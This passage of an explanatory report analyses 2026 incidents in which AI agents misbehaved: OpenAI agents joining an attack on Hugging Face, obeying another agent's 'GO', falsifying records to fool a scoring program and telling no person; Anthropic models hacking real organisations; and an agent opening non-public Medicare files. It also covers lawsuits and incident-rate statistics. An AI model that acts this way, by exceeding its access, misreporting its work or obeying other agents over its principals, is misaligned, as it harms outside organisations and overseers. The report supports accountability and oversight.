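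OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training some models to work with other agents, which is plausible. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the instructions did not cover it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. It was obeying the wrong authority, as the benefits agency's agent would if it followed an instruction a fraudster had hidden in a letter. Some of the agents that gave up their own tasks also believed they had already lost any chance of passing.

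The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined. Every agent that explained the falsification said it wanted to fool the scoring program. METR rarely found agents reasoning about hiding from people, and that reasoning was weak. But in a search of about 1,300 records, it found only between three and six agents that had considered telling a person what was happening, and none of them told anyone. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. A few agents refused to take part, although they had the same training as those that joined.

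METR's investigation leaves out much that would help settle the matter. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators admit they could not rule out that it had misled them. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

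### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Misconfigured tests had let the models reach targets outside the exercises. In one incident, a model released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners caught it.

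Anthropic did not notice any of this at the time, and two of the three organisations never did. The earliest incident therefore went unreported for more than three months, and would have remained unknown for longer if another company's accident had not prompted a search. According to ITPro, misconfigurations by a testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. If several developers use the same firm, one mistake can affect all of them, and they may all miss it.

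These incidents look like failures of readiness. The testers had asked the models to attack, and a model that mistook a real organisation for part of the exercise was doing what they had asked. Attacking after recognising that the target was real would be a failure of alignment, though even then the model might only have been trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic promised to publish an edited record of one incident and to have METR review it, which could help show what the model had understood.

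### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company reported this to the Australian government in September. California's allegations against OpenAI also include access to non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

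OpenAI operated the agent and was responsible for limiting where it could go, noticing when it went further and warning whoever it affected. The office behind the portal had not deployed an agent or chosen this one's permissions, so an assessment of its readiness to use AI would have had no deployment to assess. It needed ordinary computer security, such as access controls that withstand repeated attempts to get in and logs that show who opened which file. If those controls were weak, the office should fix them, but the weakness would not have given the agent permission to open the files.

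The benefits agency could be in the same position even if it never launches an agent. It plans to have notices to claimants ready within two days of discovering a fault, but if it learned of an intrusion only when the developer reported it three months later, the two days would start then. So one of its notification drills should begin with a message from a stranger whose agent has read claimants' files.

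An agent might open a non-public file because it followed links too readily, because the file seemed useful for its task, or because it had a hidden goal. To tell which, investigators would need to know more than that the agent opened the file. They would have to know what it was working on and what it did when something blocked it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight, and obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

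The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", which implies that it revealed something people did not already know. The two sides therefore disagree about how much OpenAI should have expected. The observations from late May support Bonta on this point, but they do not prove his claim about the company's culture.

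The two sides also describe the discovery differently. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August post, OpenAI credits its own alert on 19 July. Drawing on a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have credentials cancelled, and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Both versions may be partly right, since an alert could start an investigation that only Hugging Face could complete. If OpenAI did need a victim to tell it what its agents had done, its monitoring was worse than its August post implies.

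California is suing OpenAI and wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, impose penalties and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

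Before California sued, a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A few days before California's suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. The trade publication Sostav reports that they asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems.

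### What incident reports cannot show

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI itself reported these cases, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Nobody can turn the number into a failure rate without knowing how many times OpenAI ran its agents. Eighty failures in a million runs would be one in 12,500, while 80 in 100 million would be one in 1.25 million. The rate also depends on what counts as one failure. Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack as one incident, although about 700 agents took part.

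Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. This rate describes hacking exercises with faulty settings and includes only the incidents that the search found, so the benefits agency cannot compare it with its own limit on grave errors.

Reports can also make a developer that searches its records thoroughly appear more dangerous than one that never checks, because it will have more failures to disclose. Failures that hurt outsiders are more likely to come to light than those that stay inside a company, because a victim can report them. Minor errors, such as a wrong address entered by the benefits agency's agent, are unlikely to make the news.

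An institution can sometimes estimate how much it has missed. Suppose two teams search the agency's logs separately for grave errors. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it probably found about half of all of them:

total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different errors between them, which leaves about four that neither found. This estimate assumes that the errors one team found were no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious errors, so the true total is probably higher.

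The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has so far documented 44 incidents across the industry in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would improve the count and the explanations, but calculating an incident rate would still require companies to publish how much work their agents do.

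### Sorting the cases

| Case | Failed verification | Failed readiness | Possible self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Yes. The agent did not respect a clear instruction in live use | Yes. The agent could delete live data, and its user did not know he could restore it | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Yes. Existing tests missed the behaviour | Partly. The sandbox failed, but staff noticed and withdrew access | Weak signs. It evaded restrictions to finish tasks people had set |
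| Hugging Face attack | Yes. OpenAI had not established how the models would behave when they could not pass | Yes. Staff did not act on early signs, and the monitors were off | Disputed |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Unclear. It depends on whether the models recognised real targets | Yes. The tests could reach real organisations, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for months | Not needed to explain what happened |
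| Medicare portal | Probably. The agent opened files it had no authority to open | Yes for OpenAI, which took about three months to report it. Not applicable to the portal's owner, which had deployed nothing | Not established |

People disagree most about the Hugging Face attack. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats it as a readiness failure, and in effect California does too. OpenAI blames misaligned models as well as missing safeguards. These explanations are compatible, because better monitoring could have stopped the agents and better training might have kept them from attempting the attack. The choice between them matters mainly because a company that sees only a failure of response may add alarms without changing its training.

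Whether the attack involved self-direction depends partly on the definition. Many of these agents qualify if self-direction includes pursuing a goal that people set, but using methods the agent recognises those people did not want. A narrower definition requires a lasting goal that nobody assigned. The best evidence for that is the agents' willingness to give up their own tasks for the group, but teamwork training, hopeless tasks and messages that looked like orders could also explain it.

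Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the same model again on tasks it can solve honestly, with a message board that does not help it pass them, and checking whether it still neglects its work to serve the group. Outside investigators cannot do this at present because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted research access to it. METR could not run the model even during the investigation.
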